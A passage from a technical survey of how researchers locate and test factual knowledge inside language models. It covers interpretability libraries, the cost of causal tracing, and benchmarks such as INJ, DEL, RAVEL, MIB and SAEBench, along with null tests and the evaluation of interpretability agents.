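It is uncertain how far these findings apply to large models trained on the web. The complete failure to answer questions about memorized biographies is probably unusual, because well-known facts appear on the web in many forms, and the celebrity experiment suggests that they can help a model answer questions about similar facts that appear in only one form. Allen-Zhu and Li also found this effect with more natural biographies written by a Llama model, where accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent. Very rare facts in an unusual format are the most likely to remain inaccessible.

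Invented facts are also simpler than real ones. A real person's name, birthplace, language and employer are related, so a model can infer some facts and store others more compactly. The invented attributes are random to prevent this. That makes them a clean measure of storage, but they can't show how a model combines stored facts with guesses, which earlier experiments found GPT-2 XL often does.

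Model size may also change the results. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the most influential examples and the examples that stated the fact became more alike as models grew and saw more data. A small model could therefore exaggerate the difference between these two groups. LMEnt's models are larger than those of Zucchet and colleagues and train on real text, but they have at most 1 billion parameters, and that text comes from a single, unusually factual source.

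Much larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, also failed to recall many facts that they seemed to have encoded, which supports the general finding that a model can store a fact without being able to give it as an answer. Their failures may have other causes, however, and nobody outside the companies can check by varying the training texts and retraining the models. As a compromise, researchers can insert invented facts into the ordinary text that a larger model trains on, varying their number and wording. They then control the facts of interest while the rest of the training data stays realistic. Gottesman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues that injected synthetic facts to study how models acquire knowledge.

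## Software for these experiments

To probe, patch or edit a model, a researcher needs code that can access its internals while it runs. PyTorch, the framework in which most open models run, lets a programmer attach a function, called a hook, to any part of the network. The hook receives that part's output and can replace it. Early interpretability researchers wrote these hooks by hand. Libraries now manage them, and some add ready-made methods or a graphical interface.

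### Reading and replacing activations

Most open models run on code from Hugging Face's Transformers library, where the same part has different names in different architectures. GPT-2's layers are under `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.model.layers`, so an experiment written for one fails on the other.

*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) described how researchers in November 2025 had to choose between TransformerLens and NNsight. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created in 2022, contained its own version of each architecture, with the same part names for every model. However, somebody had to rewrite each new architecture, and the copy could differ numerically from the original. NNsight ran the original code, which kept the model's behaviour exact, but researchers had to deal with the different part names and with any changes that Hugging Face made.

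One of those changes caused errors that many researchers did not notice. Llama and Qwen layers used to return a tuple whose first item held the vectors for every prompt in the batch. Since version 4.54 of Transformers, they have returned the vectors alone, so code that takes the first item can now get the vectors for only the first prompt, without any error message.

The nnterp library is a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives model components the same names across architectures. For example, `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the same thing in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. When a model loads, nnterp checks that the outputs have the expected shapes, that interventions change the result, and that attention weights sum to one. Dumas reports that these tests caught the change in Transformers on the day it appeared, but calls them sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. The paper reports support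 for more than 50 models, but gives the number of architecture families as 16 in one place and 21 in another. Accessing attention weights requires a slower attention implementation and doesn't work for every model.

TransformerLens has since stopped rewriting models. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps Hugging Face's implementation and uses an adapter for each architecture to give its parts uniform names (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). It launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, up from about two dozen model families at the release of version 2.0. The trade-off that Dumas described therefore largely no longer applies to new work, but it still matters for older results, many of which came from rewritten models. The old loader will remain available throughout version 3.

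NNsight, now at version 0.8.4, works with any PyTorch model. The user opens a block with a prompt and writes ordinary Python inside it as if the model's internal values already existed. NNsight then runs that code while the model runs. The code can read a vector, overwrite it, or compute a gradient with respect to it.

Dumas describes pyvene, released in 2024, as a declarative framework for causal interventions. The user specifies which components to change and how, and the library makes the changes. Its interventions can include trainable parts, which makes it suitable for distributed alignment search (DAS).

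### When two copies of a model disagree

Two implementations of the same model rarely give identical numbers, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of operations affects the rounding. A developer therefore has to tell harmless rounding from a bug. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists the largest differences that normally appear between a model loaded through the new adapter and the original:

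| Number format and attention code | Normal largest difference |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, plain attention | below 0.00005 |
| 32-bit, faster attention | below 0.0005 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16), plain attention | below 0.01 |

With 32-bit numbers and plain attention, a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. The developer can repeat the comparison with 64-bit numbers. If the difference shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, it came from rounding, but if it stays the same size, the code has a bug. Typical bugs include leaving out a constant that Gemma uses to scale its token vectors and incorrectly dividing a layer's output among the attention heads.

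Rounding alone should hardly affect most experiments on facts. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, an error of 0.01 in the difference between their scores would change the probability of "Paris" by at most 0.25 percentage points, far less than the main effects in causal tracing.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to small numerical errors. Each layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and sends each token only to those with the highest selection scores. If two experts score 0.5001 and 0.5000, a tiny error can send the token to a different expert, whose output may be quite different. In tests of Mixtral in 16-bit precision, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the absolute error in the scores.

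A larger difference can be deliberate. The old TransformerLens loader changed the weights into a form that is easier to analyse. For example, it multiplied the scaling factors of each normalization step into the next weight matrix, and shifted the unembedding so that the scores of all tokens average zero. Apart from rounding, these changes leave the output probabilities the same, but they alter the intermediate vectors, so a probe or SAE trained on the original vectors may give wrong readings on the processed ones. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the new loader leaves the weights unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Anyone repeating an older experiment needs to know which form it used.

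### One interface for several methods

Libraries such as NNsight give access to activations but leave the choice of analysis to the user. *Know-MRI* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit that combines 11 existing techniques, including causal tracing, knowledge neurons, knowledge circuits, the logit lens and Patchscopes. It covers 13 datasets and nine model architectures, including BERT, Llama 2 and Qwen.

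The techniques need different inputs. The knowledge-neuron method, for example, requires several paraphrases and the right answer. Know-MRI therefore lists the fields each dataset contains and the fields each method needs, and offers only the methods that match a given dataset.

Liu and colleagues, who developed Know-MRI, compare it with six other toolkits: LIT, Ecco, LM-Debugger, VISIT, Inseq and LM-TT. They rate four of the six as accepting only one kind of input, and list Inseq as the only one of the six that covers both a model's internal parts and the influence of its input words. They give Know-MRI the top rating in every category. These ratings are their own judgments, and the comparison leaves out TransformerLens, NNsight and pyvene, which offer much more freedom to design interventions.

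An example from Liu and colleagues shows why it helps to run two methods side by side. They used the knowledge-neuron method and a newer one, FINE, to find the neurons in Llama 2 7B that matter most for the fact that Apple created MacApp. Each method listed four neurons. Only one was on both lists, and it promotes "Mac", which is part of the subject. Liu and colleagues treat this overlap as mutual support, but it is weak evidence of where the fact is stored, because the other neurons differed and the shared one doesn't promote the answer. Two of FINE's neurons do promote "Apple", but FINE uses the unembedding to choose neurons, so it favours those whose output tokens fit the answer.

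Interpreto, from December 2025, supports two other kinds of analysis. One is input attribution, which scores each word of the prompt by its influence on the output, for instance by hiding "Eiffel" and measuring the change in the score of "Paris". The other looks for concepts in activations without labels. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, divide this work into four steps:

1. Split the model at a chosen layer and record the activations there for a set of texts.
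2. Train an SAE or a simpler method to rewrite the activations as combinations of concepts.
3. Label each concept, often by showing another language model the texts that activate it most.
4. Estimate how much each concept influences the output.

In one example, Poché and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from Qwen3-0.6B using 100 news articles and had GPT-4.1 nano label them. The first three steps took less than three minutes on a 10-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Three of the labels were nearly the same: "Entity Names", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". Poché and colleagues say that when a concept makes no sense, researchers can't tell whether the model, the concept method or the labelling is at fault. The team plans to add probes but not circuit methods.

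### Editing and inspecting a model

EasyEdit provides many knowledge-editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, with a single programming interface and shared tests. This makes it easier to compare methods on the same facts, but a flaw in a shared test can make every method's score misleading, as happened when tests supplied part of the answer.

LM-Debugger, from 2022, lets users inspect a model without writing code. It shows the ten highest-ranked tokens before and after each MLP, along with the ten most active neurons. Users can search for neurons by the words they promote, and can switch a neuron off by setting its activation to zero or on by raising it to the highest activation in that layer. That highest value may be far above anything the neuron normally reaches, so, as with strong steering, a changed answer may not show what the neuron does in normal use.

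These switches leave the weights unchanged. KnowledgeDebugger, the tool that Benz and colleagues used for their case studies of ROME, adds seven editing methods from EasyEdit to LM-Debugger's interface. The user queues edits, chooses their order, and sees how each layer's top tokens change. The tool also tracks the rank of the new answer and signs of damage such as rising perplexity. It can save a complete run to a file that another researcher can load. Benz and colleagues designed it for exploring single examples before a larger experiment, which is still necessary.

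*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) is a viewer that decodes vectors with a blend of two matrices. Many models use one matrix to turn tokens into vectors and another to turn vectors into scores. The viewer relies mostly on the first in early layers and on the second in late layers, which is a simple alternative to training a tuned lens. Users can also replace part of a vector with another token's encoding. When the developers did this to correct a wrong digit in a reversed number, the model fixed that digit but added an extra one at the end.

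### Features and attribution graphs

SAELens is a library for training SAEs. TransformerLens removed its own SAE functions in version 2.0 and moved them to SAELens. Training an SAE from scratch takes a lot of data. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, so storing one layer's vectors for a billion tokens takes about 8 terabytes at two bytes per number. Training software can compute the vectors as needed instead of storing them all, but then the language model has to run throughout the training.

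Many researchers therefore use published dictionaries. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, from 2024, covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Llama Scope provides SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Each dictionary fits one place in one model, so researchers who use published dictionaries are largely limited to the models that have them.

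Neuronpedia is a website for looking up features. It shows the texts that activate each feature and the tokens that the feature promotes. It also displays attribution graphs made with circuit-tracer, an open-source library that Anthropic announced in May 2025. To build a graph, circuit-tracer needs transcoders trained for the model. The first release was demonstrated on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, both much smaller than the models that most people use.

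| Tool | Purpose | Access needed | Strengths | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | Read and replace activations | Weights | Uniform names, many architectures | Each new architecture needs an adapter |
| NNsight | Read and replace activations | Weights or a remote service | Runs original code, any PyTorch model | Part names vary |
| nnterp | Uniform names for NNsight | Weights | Tests each model as it loads | Attention weights not always available |
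| pyvene | Specify or train interventions | Weights | Suits DAS | User must design the experiment |
| Know-MRI | Run 11 methods on one fact | Weights, suitable data | Easy comparison of methods | Nine architectures, mostly older |
| Interpreto | Input attribution, concepts | Weights | Whole concept analysis in one library | No circuits or probes yet |
| EasyEdit | Edit facts | Weights | Many methods, shared tests | Some methods work only on certain models |
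| LM-Debugger | Inspect and switch neurons | Weights | No code needed | Doesn't edit weights |
| KnowledgeDebugger | Explore edits | Weights | Shows effects layer by layer | Single examples |
| SAELens | Train SAEs | Weights, much text | Custom dictionaries | Expensive for large models |
| circuit-tracer | Build attribution graphs | Weights, transcoders | Shows how features combine | Few models have transcoders |
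| Neuronpedia | Look up features and graphs | Web browser | No local computing | Only models with published features |

### A causal trace in pseudocode

Any of the four activation libraries can run a causal trace. This version restores the vector after each layer in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and uses ten samples of noise:

```
keep only facts whose correct answer is the model's top token

for each fact:
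    run the clean prompt and save every vector

    repeat 10 times:
        draw random noise for the subject's tokens
        p_noisy = P(answer) with the noise added

        for each layer:
            for each token position:
                add the same noise again
                replace this one vector with its clean value
                p_restored = P(answer)
                add (p_restored - p_noisy) / 10 to this cell

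average the grids over all facts, aligned by token role
```

The noisy run and the restored runs that follow it must use the same noise, because otherwise a difference between them could come from the noise. Prompts differ in length, so the last step groups positions by role, such as "last token of the subject".

GPT-2 splits "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into ten tokens, which gives 480 combinations of layer and position. Each noise sample requires one noisy run and 480 restored runs. With ten samples and one clean run, each fact requires 4,811 forward passes, or about 4.8 million for 1,000 facts. Tracing MLP and attention outputs as well would nearly triple the number of passes.

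Some of this work is unnecessary. The noise can't affect "The", which comes before the subject, so restoring a vector there changes nothing. Restoring a vector also leaves the layers below it as they were in the noisy run, so the program needs to recompute only the layers above. This saves about half of the remaining computation. The restored runs are independent, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process many at once.

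The gradient approximation behind edge attribution patching (EAP) can estimate the whole grid much faster. For a vector $h$, the estimated effect of restoring it is

$$(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{noisy}}) \cdot \nabla_h P(\text{answer})$$

with the gradient taken in the noisy run. One forward and one backward pass cover all 480 combinations, so ten noise samples and the clean run take 11 forward and 10 backward passes. If a backward pass costs as much as two forward passes, the total equals 31 forward passes, about 155 times fewer than for the full trace.

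As with EAP, the estimate can be badly wrong where the output has levelled off, which happens here when the noise pushes the probability close to zero. With "Paris" and "Rome" as the only possible answers, restoring a vector that raises their score difference from −6 to 0 adds 0.50 to the probability of "Paris", but the gradient estimate is only 0.015. Measuring the score difference instead of the probability removes this error, but other non-linear steps in the network can cause similar ones, so the most promising places still need patching.

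### Weights, memory and remote access

All these experiments need either the model's weights or a service that runs the researcher's code where the weights are hosted, which rules out most commercial models for outside researchers. Memory also limits which models researchers can study. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 XL takes 3 gigabytes, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16, and Llama 3.1 405B takes 810, which is more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. Compressing the weights saves memory but changes the model under study. When TransformerLens 3.0 came out, its new loader did not support spreading a model over several GPUs, and Larson listed multi-GPU support and compressed models as work for the following months.

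Computing time grows with the number of parameters and the number of layers. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter and token. By that estimate, the 1,000-fact trace of GPT-2 XL takes about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or 80 minutes on a GPU that sustains 30 trillion per second. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so tracing one ten-token prompt the same way takes 12,611 forward passes and about $1.0 \times 10^{17}$ operations. That is about 70 percent of the computation needed to trace all 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL.

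Researchers without such hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed the service with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and it offers free remote access for research. The service runs experiments on models it has already loaded. A researcher writes the same NNsight code as for a local model and adds the setting `remote=True`. NDIF hosts only open models, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J among them.

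Even when the software supports a large model, the methods may not have been tested on one. Benz and colleagues ran their main case studies on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, partly because it runs on most hardware and others can easily repeat the work. They also made one successful ROME edit in Llama 3.1 8B, after which the model gave Berlin as the capital of Madagascar. This shows that their tool runs on a larger model, but one example isn't enough to show whether the GPT-2 XL findings hold for Llama 3.1 8B.

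## Benchmarks that score the methods

Researchers have no ground truth for where an ordinary pretrained model stores a fact, so they can't check a new localization method against it. Agreement with an older method is weak evidence, because both may have the same flaw. Some benchmark designers insert information into weights they have chosen and test whether a method finds it. Others leave the location unknown and measure the effect of using a method's result, for example by switching off the neurons it identifies or swapping the feature it finds.

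### Writing a sentence into chosen weights

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) introduces one benchmark of each kind. INJ, the one with an answer key, uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older data, so they can't have memorized these sentences.

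For each sentence, the researchers take a fresh copy of the model and pick a small random share of the value vectors in its MLPs. They train only those vectors until the model can recite the sentence, and keep all other weights fixed. The neurons that these vectors belong to form the answer key. A localization method then names a fixed share of the neurons in every layer, and its score is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{chosen neurons that the method names}}{\text{all chosen neurons}}$$

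GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in total. If researchers write a sentence into 0.1 percent of them, the answer key has about 307 neurons. A method that selects 0.5 percent of each layer lists 1,536. If 250 of the 307 are on the list, recall is 81 percent, whereas a random list of that length would contain one or two. Precision is only 16 percent, and it can't exceed 20 percent because the list is five times as long as the key.

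Chang and colleagues tested five methods:

- Activations ranks neurons by how strongly they respond to the sentence.
- IG is the integrated-gradients score that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.
- Zero-Out silences neurons one at a time and measures the damage.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning. They give each neuron an adjustable mask and train all the masks together, so that the model still recites the sentence with as few neurons as possible.

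All five methods did far better than random lists of neurons, and the two pruning methods did best. Hard Concrete's recall was above 80 percent in three of four models when 0.1 percent of the vectors were trained and 0.5 percent of the neurons were listed.

These neurons may be easier to find than a naturally learned fact. Ordinary training changes every weight, but here training stored a whole sentence almost perfectly in a few hundred vectors, which may make them stand out. Recall was higher when the sentence was in 0.1 percent of the vectors than when it was in 1 percent, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the more concentrated information was easier to find. The key also omits the fixed weights, which supply grammar and related knowledge that the model needs to recite the sentence.

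### Switching off the located neurons

The other benchmark, DEL, uses texts that models memorized during pretraining, including Bible verses, poems, web addresses and postal addresses. The model can continue each text almost word for word when given its start. The experimenter switches off the neurons that a method identifies for one text, then measures the share of that text's remaining tokens that the model still predicts correctly. Repeating the measurement on the other memorized texts shows how specific the neurons are to that text.

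This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers switched off 0.5 percent of the neurons:

| Method | GPT-2 XL, target text | GPT-2 XL, other texts | Pythia 6.9B, target text | Pythia 6.9B, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Zero-Out | −46.1 | −4.8 | not run | not run |
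| IG | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random neurons | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

When the methods are scored by damage to the target text, they rank in much the same order as on INJ. The two tests have very different designs, so this agreement supports both. The ranking changes if harm to other texts counts heavily. In Pythia, Hard Concrete erased nearly twice as much of the target text as IG did, but it did three times as much damage to other texts.

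Zero-Out measures each neuron's importance by removing it alone, but it did not find the group of neurons whose removal does the most damage. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effects of single neurons don't reliably predict the effect of removing many at once. Redundancy among neurons would produce this result.

The neurons Hard Concrete identified for one postal address also affected other addresses, and similar overlap appeared among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method is imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. DEL can't be used to determine which, because it has no ground truth for where the model stores each text.

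Chang and colleagues also compared switching off a few neurons in each of 47 layers with switching off the same total number in one layer. Spreading them out erased more of the target text than using any single layer except the lowest one tested, where recall of the other texts also dropped sharply. This is evidence against storage in a single layer, although part of the difference comes from the design of the comparison, because the spread-out list contains only the top few neurons of each layer while the single-layer list has to include hundreds of lower-ranked ones.

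Neither benchmark tests facts made up of a subject, relation and object. Chang and colleagues distinguish reciting a text from knowing something that can be expressed in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments showed that a model can recite a text without having this kind of knowledge, so the neurons that matter for reciting a sentence may not matter for answering a question.

### Changing one attribute of a city

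*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find a feature that affects one attribute of an entity but not the others. The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

The test is an interchange intervention, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). Suppose a method claims to have found the feature for a city's country. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt about Paris, but replaces the value of that feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The percentages here are invented:

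| Question about Paris | Answer before | Desired answer after the swap | Share of swaps with the desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | France | Japan | 80% |
| Which continent is it on? | Europe | Europe | 70% |
| Which language do people speak there? | French | French | 30% |

The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, here 80 percent. The Iso score, short for isolation, is the average share of swaps that leave each other attribute unchanged, here 50 percent. The final score is their average:

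$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}) = 65\%$$

Because the benchmark averages the two scores, a swap that changes nothing gets nearly 50 percent overall, so a score of 50 doesn't indicate partial success. Such a swap has a Cause score close to zero, but its Iso score is about 95 percent because Llama 2 7B already answers roughly that share of the prompts correctly.

Huang and colleagues tested each method on new entities and on new prompts about entities from the training data:

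| Method | How it finds a feature | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | replaces everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | directions of greatest variation | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | learned dictionary | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | directions that predict the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | neurons whose swap changes the answer | 52.2 | 49.8 |
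| DAS | subspace whose swap changes the answer | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | the same, also trained to spare other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The methods that learn from the effects of swaps did best. Multi-task DAS has an advantage because its training goal is almost the same as the benchmark's score. The SAE learned its dictionary from text, without any information about attributes, and its reconstruction errors also disturb the model. The table is therefore good evidence about which method to use for a known attribute, but a poor test of whether a dictionary can reveal attributes that nobody has thought of.

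Of the two test sets, only the one with new entities can show whether a probe has memorized its labels. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 7. The probes were about 100 percent accurate for every attribute on new prompts about familiar cities. On new cities, accuracy was 96 percent for the continent, 78 percent for the country and 18 percent for the latitude.

A low Iso score can result from how the model works rather than from a flaw in the method. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. If a model works out a city's language from its country, changing even a perfect feature for the country will also change the language, which lowers the score. Editing datasets such as MQuAKE instead reward edits that also change the facts that depend on the edited one.

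### Circuits and variables in one benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its tasks and scores. MIB has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find causal variables, such as the country a city is in, within activations. It uses four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

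| Task | What the model does | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | names the person who receives something | the prompt |
| Multiple choice | picks the colour of a box it has just read about | the prompt |
| Arithmetic | adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits | computation |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | picks an answer to a school science question | weights and reasoning, with the options given |
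| RAVEL, variables only | states a city's country, continent or language | weights |

RAVEL is the only task in MIB that tests recall of facts about named subjects, and MIB uses only three of its attributes, all for one kind of entity. The circuit track has no fact-recall task, so a method can rank first there without having found a circuit for a fact like the Eiffel Tower's location.

For each task in that track, a researcher submits either nine circuits, which keep between 0.1 and 50 percent of the model's components, or a ranking of the components from which the organizers build the circuits. MIB computes each circuit's faithfulness with Hanna and colleagues' formula and combines the results into two scores. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve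 and a faithfulness of 1, and zero is best.

Suppose one method's circuits all have a faithfulness of 1.3 and another's all have 0.9. Averaging over circuit sizes gives the first method a CPR of 1.3 and a CMD of 0.3, and the second a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. The first method has the better CPR because its circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. CMD is the relevant score for explaining how a model recalls a fact, and the second method's is lower (better) because its circuits behave more like the model.

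Before the shared task, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) was among the best methods for finding circuits. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, its circuit-model distance (CMD), where lower is better, was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Among methods for locating variables, distributed alignment search (DAS) had the best average in every comparison except arithmetic in Gemma.

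MIB also includes a model from InterpBench that was trained to contain a known circuit. On that model, where higher scores are better and a random ranking scores 0.44, plain EAP with average activations as replacements scored 0.78 and EAP-IG on inputs scored 0.71. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG on inputs did much better, with a CMD of 0.03 compared with 0.29 for plain EAP. One artificial model isn't enough to show which ranking to trust, but the result is a reason to doubt that the circuit that best imitates a model's output is also the one closest to its real mechanism.

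### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

In November 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop reported on a MIB competition in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the scores of several existing methods. Another resampled the training data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples, which addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. The third, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

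Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable. Their tables, which include the top methods from each team, suggest a more mixed result. This one compares the best earlier method with the best submission wherever there was one:

| Task and model | CMD, earlier | CMD, submitted | CPR, earlier | CPR, submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
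| IOI, Gemma | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| ARC (easy), Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.70 | 1.63 |

The submissions improved CPR in five of nine cases and CMD in three, each time by 0.01. On several tasks CMD was already so close to zero that it could not improve much. Results also varied between models. The path method's CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, where random circuits scored 0.72.

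For causal variables, one team submitted two extensions of DAS. One adds a simple non-linear function, and the other also adds a small neural network during training. Both raised scores on RAVEL in Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are the percentage of swaps with the predicted result, averaged over layers and test sets:

| Variable | Whole vector | Neuron mask on SAE features | DAS | DAS, simple non-linear | DAS, with network |
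|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 53 | 64 | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 47 | 50 | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 47 | 55 | 63 | 72 | 72 |

These gains of 8 to 12 points are much larger than those on the circuit track, which were at most 4 points on multiple choice and zero on arithmetic. Arad and colleagues warn that the higher scores may not reflect variables the model itself uses, citing Sutter and colleagues' results on flexible maps. They call for more controls, and an untrained copy of Llama would be one.

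### Random dictionaries and random networks

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores sparse autoencoders on eight evaluations, including RAVEL. Some measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations with few features, or how easily a language model can describe the features. Others test whether the features separate related concepts, or whether removing some of them makes the model lose a chosen body of knowledge. Across more than 200 autoencoders, better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries of features inside larger ones, were slightly worse on the usual measures but clearly better at separating concepts.

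A score from such a suite can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score a meaningless dictionary would get. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on tests of interpretability, probing and causal editing. On artificial data with known features, trained SAEs reconstructed the activations well but recovered few of the true features.

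Part of the reason may be that an SAE reads from the model being studied along one set of directions and writes back along another. Even if the write directions are random, training can adjust the read directions so that a feature becomes active on texts about Paris. A language model given those texts will label the feature "Paris". The label correctly describes when the feature is active, but it doesn't show that the model being studied represents Paris along the feature's write direction.

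In a different control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) kept the SAE intact and randomized the language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reports that features from untrained transformers got similar interpretability scores to features from trained ones. Even an untrained network gives different tokens different vectors, so a feature can respond to the word "Paris" although the network has never learned where the Eiffel Tower is. Features can therefore get high interpretability scores even when the model has no factual knowledge.

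*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, is named after a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" regions in its brain because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that input attribution, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of random networks. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

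### What a null test should include

A null test runs the whole procedure where the claimed fact or mechanism is known to be absent. For a claim about facts, an untrained copy of the model is a good start, provided the researcher tunes the method on it as thoroughly as on the trained one. But an untrained model's activations also differ in ways unrelated to facts. A closer comparison is a model trained on invented biographies that give each person different attributes from those the original model learned. This model has the same abilities and was trained on the same kind of text, so if the method still finds the original attributes, they must come from the method itself.

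The method should also be compared with a random version of itself, using random features that are active as often and as strongly, random circuits of the same size, or random neurons in the same layers. For intervention tests, the simplest baselines are changing nothing and replacing everything. The RAVEL results show how much the change-nothing baseline can matter.

A null test also has to repeat the search for the strongest effect. If each of the 480 cells in GPT-2 XL's causal trace of a ten-token prompt has a 5 percent chance of looking significant by accident, about 24 will look significant even in a model that holds no fact. The researcher can allow for this by recording only the highest effect in each random run. If 3 of 99 random runs match or exceed the highest effect in the real trace, the chance of a result this strong without the fact is about 4 percent, or (3 + 1)/(99 + 1).

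Passing such a test rules out only the alternative explanations that the researcher included. For example, a probe may score higher on a trained network than on an untrained one only because it detects that the Eiffel Tower is famous.

### Scoring automated researchers

Language models can now run many of these experiments themselves, so researchers need a way to grade their conclusions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed explanations, ran experiments with the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, and settled on a description. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 compared the descriptions with those in the original papers.

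The agent did fairly well by this measure, as did a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust both scores.

Some published answers were doubtful. One paper described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that token only 42 percent of the time. An agent that correctly rejected the published label would lose points.

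Claude had also memorized at least one answer, since it could list the heads of the IOI circuit and their functions without any experiments. During the analysis, it gave no sign of recognizing the task, and its descriptions mostly avoided the original terms. Haklay and colleagues then mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. Performance hardly changed at moderate levels but fell sharply when the scrambled share exceeded 70 percent, so memory alone can't explain the scores. The stable results at moderate levels could come from memory or from real patterns still visible through the noise.

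An alternative that doesn't require published answers is to swap the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's output changes. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should change the output little. The silhouette score rates a grouping from −1 to 1, and is higher when heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group. On the five tasks tested, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the published groupings between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groupings between −0.13 and 0.07 on average.

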